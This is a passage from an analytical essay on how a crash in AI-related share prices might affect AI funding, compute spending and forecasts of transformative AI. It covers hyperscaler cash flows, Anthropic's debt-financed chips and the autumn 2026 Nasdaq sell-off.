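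Potential buyers have shown little eagerness so far. When someone asked Musk whether he was talking down neocloud shares so he could buy one, he answered, "SpaceX is not buying any neoclouds. Pointless." The Daily Upside reports that Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips sitting in warehouses because it lacks the power and finished buildings to run them. More chips wouldn't help it much, even at a low price.

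A failed neocloud's power connection might help keep the delay small. Feeley expects most of the recoverable value to lie in sites that already have electricity and in the right to connect to the grid. If Amazon bought such a site and filled it with chips from its warehouses, the world would have more working compute. This argument seems sounder than the one about cheap chips, though it only applies while power is the main shortage.

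### Governments as substitute funders

If private investors left, governments might pay instead. Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley’s AI investment bubble bursts?* predicts that developers would seek backing from Washington and from the Gulf monarchies, which control large state investment funds. It suggests the end of the boom could be a minor event in the pursuit of AGI, but gives no figures for what these backers might contribute.

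China could also keep AI development going if US investment collapsed. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a US crash could help China in the long run. Chinese AI draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and the work is spread across universities, smaller firms and hedge funds, so a US market crash would do it less damage. American companies, short of money, would raise their prices and turn to defense contracts. Chinese companies could then win over the rest of the world, especially developing countries, with cheaper open models. ORF Middle East's *The geopolitical implications of the looming AI bubble* also warns that the US could lose ground, because it has put AI ahead of other technologies while China has spread its resources more widely.

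Chatham House's case rests partly on the assumption that language models were reaching a plateau, which progress in 2026 has contradicted. Its point about funding doesn't depend on that assumption. But China could overtake the US because the US had slowed down, and in that case transformative AI would still arrive later than it would have without the crash. The Chinese strategy that Chatham House describes favors small, cheap models and steady improvement over revolutionary breakthroughs. That could speed up adoption, so that AI changes how people live and work sooner, but it would do less to speed up the development of the necessary systems. Beijing might change its strategy if it saw a chance to take the lead, though it would also feel less pressure to hurry if American developers were struggling.

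Known public commitments are small beside private spending. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for semiconductors. China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centers. The Pentagon contracts that Chatham House mentions, which went to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, were worth up to $200 million each. Together these commitments total roughly $120 billion over several years, much of it for chip factories. The five technology giants plan to spend almost seven times as much in 2026 alone. Even if governments have since doubled their commitments, the total would be less than a third of what the five companies plan to spend that year.

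Governments wouldn't have to replace all the private money to keep research going. Most of it pays for computers that serve customers or that developers outside the frontier use. A rich country could afford to match OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 at one national laboratory if it considered the matter urgent enough. Sustaining the growth would be much harder, since two more years of tripling would raise the budget to $450 billion. Direct public funding could therefore preserve a smaller effort, perhaps a very capable one, but probably couldn't continue the boom.

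A loan guarantee would support more construction for the same public money. The government promises to repay lenders if the borrower defaults, so private lenders keep supplying the cash. If it guaranteed $400 billion of loans, 10% of them defaulted and lenders recovered half of the defaulted debt, the public would pay $20 billion. Losses would be higher after a crash. If 40% of the loans defaulted and lenders recovered only a quarter, the public would pay $120 billion, still far less than the $400 billion of construction supported.

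OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has suggested that such a guarantee might be necessary, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. is betting the economy on scaling AI*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and said, "We can't afford to go backwards", though he later qualified the remark. A government that feared a recession would have a reason to act even if it cared little about AGI, but it would have to explain to voters why it was rescuing some of the richest companies in the world.

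## The case that a crash would mainly be evidence about AI

A crash could push forecasts of transformative AI back by several years even if every developer kept its funding. Someone asked about this kind of shift on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025. They believed that investors were paying for productivity gains that language models weren't delivering. Scaling also seemed to them to be reaching its limits, because each tenfold increase in compute brought less practical benefit than the last and was harder to pay for, and developers would soon run short of text to train on. If so, a crash would happen because the technology had disappointed, and people who expected AGI soon should treat it as evidence against their view.

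The person who warned of "no more free money" treated finance as an indicator of AGI as well as an input to it. If heavy investment is a sign that AGI may be near, losing that investment is a sign that it may not be. But they expected to change their forecast only slightly if the cause of the crash was unclear. Prices might fall because of export controls on rare earths, trouble at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, or one struggling company's decision to give up on language models. Direct evidence of what models can do and how widely people use them would probably be more useful.

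### When progress stalls first

Slower AI progress can be a cause of a crash as well as a result. If new models improve less than expected, customers might hold back, revenue forecasts drop, and investors sell. Someone who noticed only the crash and the slow progress after it would blame the crash for a slowdown that had already begun.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told The Guardian he saw a "clear possibility" that researchers would hit an unforeseen difficulty and fail to solve it quickly, as quoted in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. That could cause a financial crash, because many of the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace. However, Bengio called a stall "a minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely.

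A crash could considerably raise the probability that AI progress has stalled, even if a stall seemed unlikely beforehand. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a stall over the next few years and a 90% chance that a stall would cause a crash. Without a stall, there is a 25% chance of a crash for some other reason. The total chance of a crash is then about 35%, of which 13.5 percentage points come from stalls. Someone who learns only that a crash has happened should raise the probability of a stall from 15% to 39%.

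In practice people would know more than that, because they can test the models. If new models keep improving as fast as before, progress hasn't stalled, whatever share prices have done. The order of events also helps, because a stall that caused a crash should show up before prices fall, while a slowdown caused by the crash should come later, probably after the lag of a couple of years that Todd described.

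Investors might hear about a stall first, since developers test their models long before releasing them. But public markets can also lag. David Cahn, who invests in young AI companies, claims to see data at least six months to a year before the wider market. His *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn 2026), written during the autumn 2026 sell-off, describes AI capabilities as "jumping upwards", with rapid gains in chip design, hardware engineering and battery research. Cahn has money at stake in AI's success, but he also expected share prices to keep falling.

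Opinion about whether AI progress has stalled can change within months. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in summer 2025 and revived talk of a stall. Landymore writes that Google's Gemini 3 had restored some of the lost confidence by November. A crash in September 2025 would have looked like good evidence that progress had stalled, but the progress made in 2026 would have shown that interpretation to be wrong.

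### How far a crash should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date. The forecaster also thinks that a crash has a 20% chance of happening first if transformative AI is coming by then, and a 50% chance if it isn't. After a crash, the probability that it is coming becomes:

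(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%

The forecast drops by 21 percentage points, even though the crash delayed nothing, because the crash made one of the two possibilities look more likely. The size of the drop depends on how different the two crash probabilities are. If they were 30% and 40%, the forecast would fall only to 43%. Real forecasts are messier because someone who thinks crashes also delay AI has a second reason to expect a crash and a late arrival to go together.

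The person who distinguished inputs from indicators also said that anyone who lengthens their timeline when the market collapses should shorten it when the market soars. Someone who dismissed years of rising prices as hype can't consistently treat a fall as proof that transformative AI is further away. In the same example, if the date passes without a crash beforehand, or if a crash becomes impossible, the probability rises to 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%. The two results, weighted by their chances of 35% and 65%, average out to the original 50%. A forecaster who plans to subtract 21 points after a crash must therefore be willing to add about 12 if there isn't one.

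The two changes needn't be equal, though. In another discussion on the forum, a skeptic of near-term AGI compared investment with chess. If computers still couldn't play chess competently, AGI would be far away, but IBM's Deep Blue played it well in 1996 and AGI didn't follow. The skeptic thought, as *Finance and AI Timelines* had argued, that investors were hoping for little more than an ordinary new technology, so high prices were only weak evidence that AGI was near. Failing to meet even those modest hopes would be strong evidence that it wasn't. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if such failures are rare. But the argument assumes that prices fall because AI can't do the work, and they often fall for other reasons.

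### Crashes with other causes

Nvidia's shares had already more than halved in 2018, before their fall in 2022, and AI kept improving after both falls. In 2024, the prices of Nvidia options (contracts that pay out if the share price moves far enough) implied about a 15% chance that the shares would halve within a year. Falls of that size are too common to be strong evidence about AI.

Politics and interest rates can lower prices without any change in the technology. In 2026 investors faced higher US interest rates, the midterm elections and turmoil at Nvidia, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Debt can have the same effect. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) reports the European Central Bank's warning that a boom built on borrowing may end in wasted capital and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the world economy.

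Competition from cheaper AI models could also cause a crash. *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the ECB thinks such models could undermine the earnings investors expect. They would hurt the companies that sell expensive models, but they would also give more people access to the same capability. A crash caused this way might even be a reason to expect AI to change the economy sooner.

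Sometimes the news behind a fall in share prices suggests that AI is advancing quickly. On September 14, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% and those of the memory maker Micron fell 5.3% after AI executives called for a slowdown in AI development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). These losses were small, and a real slowdown would delay AI, but the executives would have had no need to call for one if progress had already stalled.

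Chow, Halperin and Mazlish raise a more general objection in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, calling the attempt "simply futile". Shares would be worthless if transformative AI were hostile to people. If it were friendly, governments might take the profits. The company that built it might also not be publicly traded, though this point was stronger before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

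Their last reason is that expecting transformative AI could lower share prices. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. When a share pays the same amount D every year, its fair price is D/r, where r is again the return investors demand. If D is $5 and r is 5%, the share is worth $100. If AI raises D to $7.50 but r doubles to 10%, the share is worth only $75. So a crash that followed a rise in interest rates could, in principle, be a sign that investors had come to expect transformative AI sooner. The rises of 2026, however, came from central banks responding to inflation driven by energy prices, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

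One commenter accepted most of these points but thought Chow and colleagues had overstated their conclusion. The commenter proposed looking at semiconductor shares relative to the rest of the market. Most large chipmakers are publicly listed, are hard for new competitors to displace, and have usually gained when people expected more demand for computers. This comparison removes much of the effect of interest rates and recessions, which also affect other shares. It still can't separate weaker demand for AI from stronger competition among chipmakers, but it is a better signal than the level of the Nasdaq.

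### Whether a bubble rules out near-term AGI

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a LessWrong post, makes the boldest claim, that a bubble would prove large language models (LLMs) aren't a quick path to AGI. If they were, the post argues, "we'd certainly not be in a bubble". The signs of a bubble it lists include low returns for businesses that bought AI, no surge of new products and no mass unemployment.

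Cahn had made a similar connection in October 2025, when he wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade. If that is right, investors who abandon those projects are also giving up on AGI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagreed. In Landymore's article, he compares AI spending with the roughly $600 billion a year that the oil and gas industry spends, and argues that changes to advertising, search and software could justify the AI investment. AI spending has since passed that figure, but investors can still have reasons unrelated to AGI for putting money in or taking it out.

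The LessWrong post's argument is valid, but its premise is doubtful, and the post supplies the best counterargument. Like Krugman, it accepts that AI companies might fail to capture the value of their technology, even if it is "completely transformational". Open models were then between a few months and a year behind the best ones, so a competitor could run one cheaply and undercut the leaders. AGI wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. If rivals could copy it within a year, its price might soon fall to little more than the cost of running it, and shareholders who had paid for decades of high profits would lose most of their money.

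Investors can also be right that AGI is coming but wrong about when. A commenter on the post, whose own median forecast for AGI was about ten years away, thought people who had been promised it in two to five years would have plenty of time to become disillusioned. Suppose a company's shareholders will receive $100 billion when AGI arrives, and they demand a return of 15% a year. If they expect the money in four years, they will value the company at $57 billion. If it will actually take ten years, the company is worth $25 billion. The market price is then more than twice what it should be, which makes it a bubble even though AGI still arrives in ten years.

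Some of the listed signs have also weakened. Morgan Stanley expects profit margins at companies that have adopted AI to widen by 4.6 percentage points in 2026, more than in the S&P 500 as a whole, according to Hindustan Times' *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?*. A bubble is therefore mainly evidence against the possibility that AGI will arrive within a few years and AI's current owners will keep the profits. It is much weaker evidence against AGI that arrives a little later or makes money for someone else.

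### Which crashes should change a forecast

The table splits the 20% and 50% crash probabilities from the earlier example by cause. The figures are invented, and the forecast before the crash is again 50%.

| Cause of the crash | Chance if transformative AI is coming by the date | Chance if it isn't | Forecast after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, politics or debt | 10% | 10% | 50% |
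| Competition that removes profits | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Customers buying less than expected | 4% | 15% | 21% |
| Stalled progress | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Unknown | 20% | 50% | 29% |

The 29% is an average for someone who doesn't know why prices fell. Anyone who can identify the cause should change their forecast by much more or not at all. A forecaster who had already noticed a stall and allowed for it shouldn't lower the forecast again when prices fall because of it.

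Weak demand is the hardest case to judge. Shortly before the sell-off of autumn 2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo pointed out that analysts expected the cash flows of technology companies selling AI to double between 2025 and 2028, but predicted much smaller gains for the companies buying it. If the buyers get little from AI, its effect on the economy will come later than many people hope. But they may only need time to reorganize their work, in which case transformative systems could still arrive on schedule. Forecasters who date transformative AI by its economic effects should therefore react more strongly to weak demand than those who date it by when the systems first exist.

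Writing down such probabilities before a crash would help. The skeptic who compared investment with chess feared that believers in near-term AGI would explain a crash away, or push their predictions back a year at a time without reconsidering the reasons for them. Another LessWrong commenter worried about the opposite mistake, expecting opinion about AGI to flip "from inevitability to impossibility" after a crash and many people to go along with it. If hundreds of forecasters lengthened their timelines in the same month, most would be reacting to the same prices and to each other, so their agreement would add little evidence.

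## Whether falling share prices would cut spending on compute

For most of its history, Alphabet could have kept buying computers through a stock market crash, because it didn't need to sell shares or borrow to pay for them. In the spring of 2026, it spent more cash in a quarter than it took in for the first time, Fortune (2026) reported. By autumn, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX were doing the same, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found that Microsoft was the only one of the five biggest spenders still covering its spending with the cash it brought in.

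A company that relies on investors for part of its budget may have to cut that part if those investors stop funding it. How far total spending on compute would fall depends on how much of the largest companies' budgets comes from investors, and on what happens to the smaller companies that also buy and rent chips.

### Who pays for the chips

The hyperscalers pay for compute first with cash from their businesses, then by selling bonds and, lately, shares. A crash would raise the interest rate on new bonds, but this would hardly matter to companies of their size. Amazon's operating cash flow fell about $42 billion short of its spending over the year to September 2026. If it had borrowed that sum at three percentage points more than usual, it would have paid about $1.3 billion a year in extra interest, less than 1% of its operating cash flow. The hyperscalers are more likely to cut spending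 because shareholders object or cloud customers stop buying than because interest rates rise.

Frontier labs pay for compute by selling shares, earning revenue and signing long leases under which another company buys the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to spend $1.3 trillion on compute through the end of 2030, according to Bloomberg Opinion (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. It had grown by around 50% in three months, down from 140% earlier in the year. The two labs can carry out their plans only if revenue keeps multiplying or investors cover the shortfall, so a crash in share prices would hurt them the next time they had to raise money.

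A crash would affect neoclouds sooner, because they borrow at high interest rates to build each new datacenter. Lake Mariner, one of the projects in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, which costs $248 million a year in interest. At 12%, the same loan would cost $384 million a year, and the developer would have to find a tenant willing to pay much more rent or leave the site empty. Projects that had already borrowed at a fixed rate could continue.

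Some chip suppliers have also taken on part of the risk by guaranteeing their customers' debts, which helps those customers buy more chips. These suppliers pay only if a customer defaults, which is most likely during a crash.

### What the largest companies could pay for themselves

The argument that cash-rich companies would keep building can be checked against their results up to October 2026. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) gives figures for Alphabet's capital expenditure and free cash flow which imply that its operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft's operations brought in $58.0 billion, according to IT之家's *微软 2027 财年第一财季营收 922.79 亿美元、同比增 19%* (2026), and CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that $18.6 billion of that remained after capital expenditure. The other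 figures come from results published by Amazon (2026), Meta (2026) and Oracle (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Share of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July–September | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | 82% |
| Amazon | year to September | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn | 80% |
| Meta | July–September | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | 94% |
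| Microsoft | July–September | $58.0bn | $39.4bn | +$18.6bn | 147% |
| Oracle | June–August | $23.1bn | $28.5bn | −$5.4bn | 81% |

Microsoft's headline capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, so about $6 billion of it did not come out of that quarter's cash.

If these four companies couldn't borrow, sell shares or use savings, Amazon would have to cut its planned spending by a fifth, Alphabet by slightly less and Meta by 6%, while Microsoft wouldn't have to cut at all. At the latest rates, a year of operations would bring in about $169 billion in cash at Alphabet, $168 billion at Amazon and $131 billion at Meta. Microsoft's operations brought in almost $183 billion in its last fiscal year. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending at $720 billion to $740 billion, including about $170 billion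 for Microsoft. They could therefore pay for roughly $640 billion from operations alone, which is 11% to 14% less than they planned.

That is a small cut for such an extreme assumption, and the companies' savings would make it smaller still. Meta held $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover shortfalls like the latest one for almost ten years. Alphabet held about $120 billion in bonds, deposits and similar assets in June (Alphabet 2026). Its debts had doubled in six months to $101 billion, but only $2 billion of that was due within a year, and some of its new sterling bonds run until 2126. Lenders who lost faith in AI could refuse to lend Alphabet more, but they mostly couldn't demand early repayment.

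Keeping up the growth in spending would be harder. In July Wall Street forecast that the four companies' spending could pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). If their cash from operations didn't grow, they would have about $650 billion, a third less than the forecast. If it grew by 29% at all four, as Amazon's did over the past year, they would have about $840 billion, enough to spend more than in 2026 without new money from investors, but less than the forecast.

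The companies don't appear to plan to stay within these limits. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, together more than four times its shortfall, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Analysts expected its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending September 2027. Amazon's net debt, including leases, has reached $157.7 billion, and Hargreaves Lansdown expects the company's spending to rise meaningfully again in 2027 (*Amazon (Q3 Results)*). Amazon's quarterly interest bill rose from $538 million to $1.7 billion in a year, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). It can easily afford that out of an operating profit of $28.1 billion.

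Cash from operations is a less reliable source of funding for AI spending than it looks, because some of it now comes from AI. Amazon's cloud business brings in 23% of the company's revenue but 63% of its operating profit. If a crash halved the cloud profit, Amazon's pre-tax profit would fall by about $36 billion a year, and cash from its operations would cover only about 60% of its planned spending for 2026. Halving is a harsh assumption, since many cloud customers are ordinary businesses storing ordinary data, and Hargreaves Lansdown says the cloud's order backlog comes from a wide mix of customers, not just a handful of labs. But a crash in which customers lost interest in AI would still reduce the cash available for AI spending.

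Microsoft has the most room to keep spending on compute if share prices fall. It expects free cash flow to stay positive for its whole fiscal year, even with $50 billion of capital expenditure in the next quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. It also paid shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and buybacks in the latest quarter, and could stop the buybacks if it needed the money. Alphabet no longer has that option because it bought back no shares in the first half of 2026. Microsoft did spend $5 billion less than forecast in the latest quarter, but it said other companies had delivered capacity late and its own plans hadn't changed.

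### Oracle's limit

Oracle is the weakest of the five, and its 81% in the table overstates how much of its spending it can cover by itself. Of the $23.1 billion that its operations brought in, $11.4 billion came from customers paying in advance for computing that Oracle has yet to supply. Such a payment works much like a loan that Oracle repays in computing time. Without these prepayments, Oracle's operations brought in about $31 billion over the year to August 2026, enough to cover only 41% of the $75.7 billion it spent on datacenters and equipment.

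Oracle owed $125 billion at the end of August and held $36 billion in cash. The rating agency S&P Global had downgraded Oracle's debt to one notch above junk status, at which many cautious funds stop lending. Oracle also relies heavily on one customer, OpenAI, which loses money.

Investors have already put pressure on Oracle's spending plans. In June the company said its capital expenditure would be up to $95 billion in its new fiscal year, including up to $25 billion that it expected customers to repay, and that it would raise nearly $40 billion. Its shares fell 8.9% in extended trading, according to CNA's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*. In late October Oracle promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal 2030, and forecast that spending would peak in the current fiscal year and the next. CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending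 worries with plan to turn cash flow positive* reported that the shares rose more than 8%.

Oracle may have reached the end of a building cycle, since it still expects revenue to more than triple by fiscal 2030. But the promise ties its future spending to the cash it can earn or collect from customers in advance. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have to cut its plans or break the promise, and a crash would make both more likely. A fall in share prices could therefore reduce Oracle's spending on compute in the way the pessimists describe. Oracle's spending is about a tenth of what the other four plan to spend, though, so even a severe cut there would reduce the total less than a modest one at Amazon and Alphabet.

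### How Anthropic borrowed for its chips

Labs have found lenders willing to finance far more hardware than the labs could buy themselves. Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan.

The larger part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. (Datacenters are usually measured by the electrical power they need.) It works as follows:

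1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for this one purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
3. It buys the racks of chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages, with around $24 billion due out by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
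5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems go into use, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale money goes to the lenders, and Broadcom covers what most of them are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The lenders fall into three groups, which take different amounts of risk.

| Group | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backing | Order of repayment |
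|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | yes | before B |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | no | last |

Group B lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders for relying on Anthropic and the resale value of its racks. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI points out that this is the most Broadcom's promise could be worth to the A2 lenders, because part of the difference compensates group B for being repaid last.

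The smaller part pays for five datacenters with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. At each site, a developer's project company borrows to construct the buildings and rents them to Fluidstack, which rents them to Anthropic. The debts total about $15.2 billion, and Google protects lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, which TeraWulf is developing, Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease that it can extend twice. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a fee to end it. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for this support. Epoch AI suspects that lenders still wanted 7.75% interest because construction might run late and Google's support has conditions and limits.

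Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped to an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May, so they were counting on future growth. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at an average of 6% would take about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's revenue when it announced its plans, but only about an eighth of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

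This is good evidence of what lenders will do in a boom, but weaker evidence of their confidence in the labs, because Broadcom backed all but 13% of the chip debt. Epoch AI also published the study in August 2026, before the autumn sell-off, and expected that labs could finance much larger projects provided the labs and the market kept growing.

### When guarantor and borrower weaken together

A guarantee protects lenders best when the guarantor's finances depend on different things from the borrower's. Broadcom and Google have longer records and more varied income than Anthropic, but both sell to AI companies, so a crash could hurt all three at once.

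Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when it still owed $20 billion of the backed debt. If only Anthropic were in trouble, other labs would want the racks. The racks might sell for $15 billion, and Broadcom would pay the remaining $5 billion. If the whole industry were in trouble, the racks might sell for only $4 billion, and Broadcom would owe $16 billion in a year when its own chip orders had probably collapsed.

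Alphabet's position is more complicated because it sells Anthropic computing power, owns part of the company and backs the rent on its datacenters. People call these arrangements circular deals because a supplier's money or credit helps a customer buy from the supplier. They make a boom look better than it is. In the second quarter of 2026 Alphabet reported a profit of $112 billion, the largest quarterly profit any company had made, but 69% of it came from a rise in the estimated value of its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. The next quarter its share holdings lost $8.7 billion. Neither the gain nor the loss changed how much cash Alphabet had for buying chips.

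If Anthropic failed, Alphabet would lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake, and would have to pay on its guarantees. Alphabet reports that the most it could owe on datacenter guarantees in general rose from $16.9 billion to $43.8 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about as much as its operations bring in every three months, and the guarantees run for up to 15 years, so Alphabet could almost certainly honor them. It also has the right to take over the leases and use the datacenters itself or rent them to someone else. Much of the computing power would keep running under a new owner or tenant, which suggests that the guarantees would protect existing compute fairly well.

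New projects would be in more danger. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone have described the Anthropic deal as the start of a program to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for frontier labs through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would take close to $700 billion of debt, and lenders who wanted the same protection would need guarantees for about $600 billion. After a crash, they would probably want more protection. A supplier that had just paid billions to cover one failed customer would be reluctant to guarantee another, and its guarantee would be worth less if its own credit had weakened.

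### Which commitments bind

Contracts would keep some spending going after investors changed their minds. In June 2026 Alphabet had $707 billion of fixed or guaranteed commitments, mostly long-term agreements to secure the production of components for its datacenters and inventory. It expects to fulfil most of them by 2030. If it spread the payments evenly over four and a half years, it would pay about $157 billion a year, close to everything its operations now bring in. Some of those components will go into systems that it sells to other companies, so the figure overstates how much it must spend on its own computers. Even so, it would struggle to halve its purchases in the year after a crash unless its suppliers agreed.

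Alphabet has also signed $85.2 billion of leases that it can't cancel, mainly for datacenters, which start between 2026 and 2031. Its energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, and it would owe substantial fees for ending them early. It also has $122.8 billion of buildings and equipment that it has bought or begun but not yet put to use, so more capacity would come into service even if it ordered nothing else.

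Annual spending forecasts are not binding. In October Meta was still working out its 2027 budget, and could lower it without breaking any promise except to investors who wanted faster growth. Some announced funding is also conditional. For example, Alphabet has agreed to put up to $20 billion into an unnamed private company through 2030, but only if that company meets operational and financial targets, which it might well miss in a crash.

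Google's backing for the leases at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's datacenter site, takes effect only when each lease begins. Until then, lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to finish the buildings. If TeraWulf ran out of money first, the site could sit unfinished even though a tenant had signed for it and Google had agreed to back the rent.

A contract also protects spending only as long as the customer can pay. Oracle's customers had signed up for $638 billion of future services by June and $664 billion by August. Oracle expected to receive 12% of the June total within a year and another 34% in the two years after that. The remaining 54%, about $345 billion, was more than three years away. Oracle has to build for these customers long before it knows whether they will have the money, and it would have good reason to stop building if it came to doubt them. The contracts therefore make a sharp fall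 in spending unlikely in the first year after a crash, but they protect spending much less in later years.

### Moving chips from research to customers

A lab that can no longer raise money can still switch some of its research computers to serving customers, which might bring in enough revenue to keep it in business. If it has leased its chips for five years, it owes the same rent whether they run experiments, serve customers or stand idle. Meta says it can similarly move its capacity between training models, improving its core business and supporting new products.

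Take a lab that spends $10 billion a year on research compute, $10 billion on serving customers and $5 billion on staff and everything else. Its revenue is $20 billion, so investors have to supply the other $5 billion. If they stop, the lab must move enough compute to earn that amount:

compute to move = shortfall ÷ revenue from each dollar of compute moved

Customers currently bring in $2 for each dollar of compute that serves them. The table shows what happens if the extra compute earns that much or less.

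| Revenue per dollar of compute moved | Compute moved | Research compute left |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.5bn | $7.5bn |
| $1.00 | $5bn | $5bn |
| $0.50 | $10bn | none |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the cause of the crash matters to a lab. If share prices fell because interest rates rose, customers might still want more computing than anyone could sell them, as they did in autumn 2026, and the lab would cut a quarter of its research. If the cause was a fall in demand, the lab might cut all of its research and still not survive.

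Competition could push a lab toward the lower rows even without a collapse in demand. Bloomberg Opinion reports that the computing power for running AI is getting more expensive while the price of using AI falls. Cheaper models with downloadable weights now handle more than a third of the AI text that businesses process, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a survey of 200 companies. Microsoft and Meta, both large customers of Anthropic, have cut their own staff's use of its models to save money. If several labs moved chips from research to serving customers at the same time, they would compete for the same buyers, and each would earn less from the chips it moved.

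A lab that stopped research altogether would soon be selling an outdated model, and its customers could switch to a rival within weeks. So most labs that survived would continue much of their research, and might pay for it partly by dropping products or laying off sales staff.

But a lab that keeps most of its current research compute can still fall far behind its plans. If the lab in the example had planned to raise its spending on research compute from $10 billion to $30 billion but had to cut it to $7.5 billion, it would have a quarter of the research compute it had planned.

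## What the sell-off of autumn 2026 shows

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record 27,600 points on October 6, 2026. Over the next six and a half weeks it fell 18%. Lenders grew cautious, OpenAI struggled to raise money, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The episode is a partial test of whether lower share prices reduce AI spending and whether lower spending slows progress in capability, though only the first effect had much time to appear.

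### Six weeks down, two weeks up

The October losses were moderate. The Nasdaq ended the month 7.8% below its record (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Two days in November were much worse. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the largest companies on the exchange lost $2.5 trillion in market value, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff*. On November 20, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28% and lost the last of its gains for the year (The Standard, 2026).

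Prices then rose almost as abruptly as they had fallen. Nvidia reinstated its chief executive on November 23, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, jumped nearly 7% in a day. Two days later the index briefly traded 20% below its record close, the usual threshold for a bear market, before bargain hunters returned (The Korea Times, *Nasdaq, S&P 500 ease, but off lows of the day*, 2026). The rebound lasted into December, but AI shares fell sharply again on December 4.

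| Date | Nasdaq Composite at close | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 27,600 | |
| October 30 | about 25,450 | 7.8% |
| November 20 | about 22,610 | 18% |
| November 25 | 23,586 | 14.5% |
| November 27 | 24,130 | 12.6% |
| December 1 | 24,800 | 10.1% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | 12.4% |

The closing levels come from AktienCheck.de's *Wall Street* (2026), RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Close Mixed Following Early Sell-Off* (2026), The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The levels for October 30 and November 20 are calculated from reported percentage changes.

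The fall was large but not yet lasting, so it doesn't count as a crash. An economist quoted on December 4 in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* said the AI bubble was "deflating" and had not burst.

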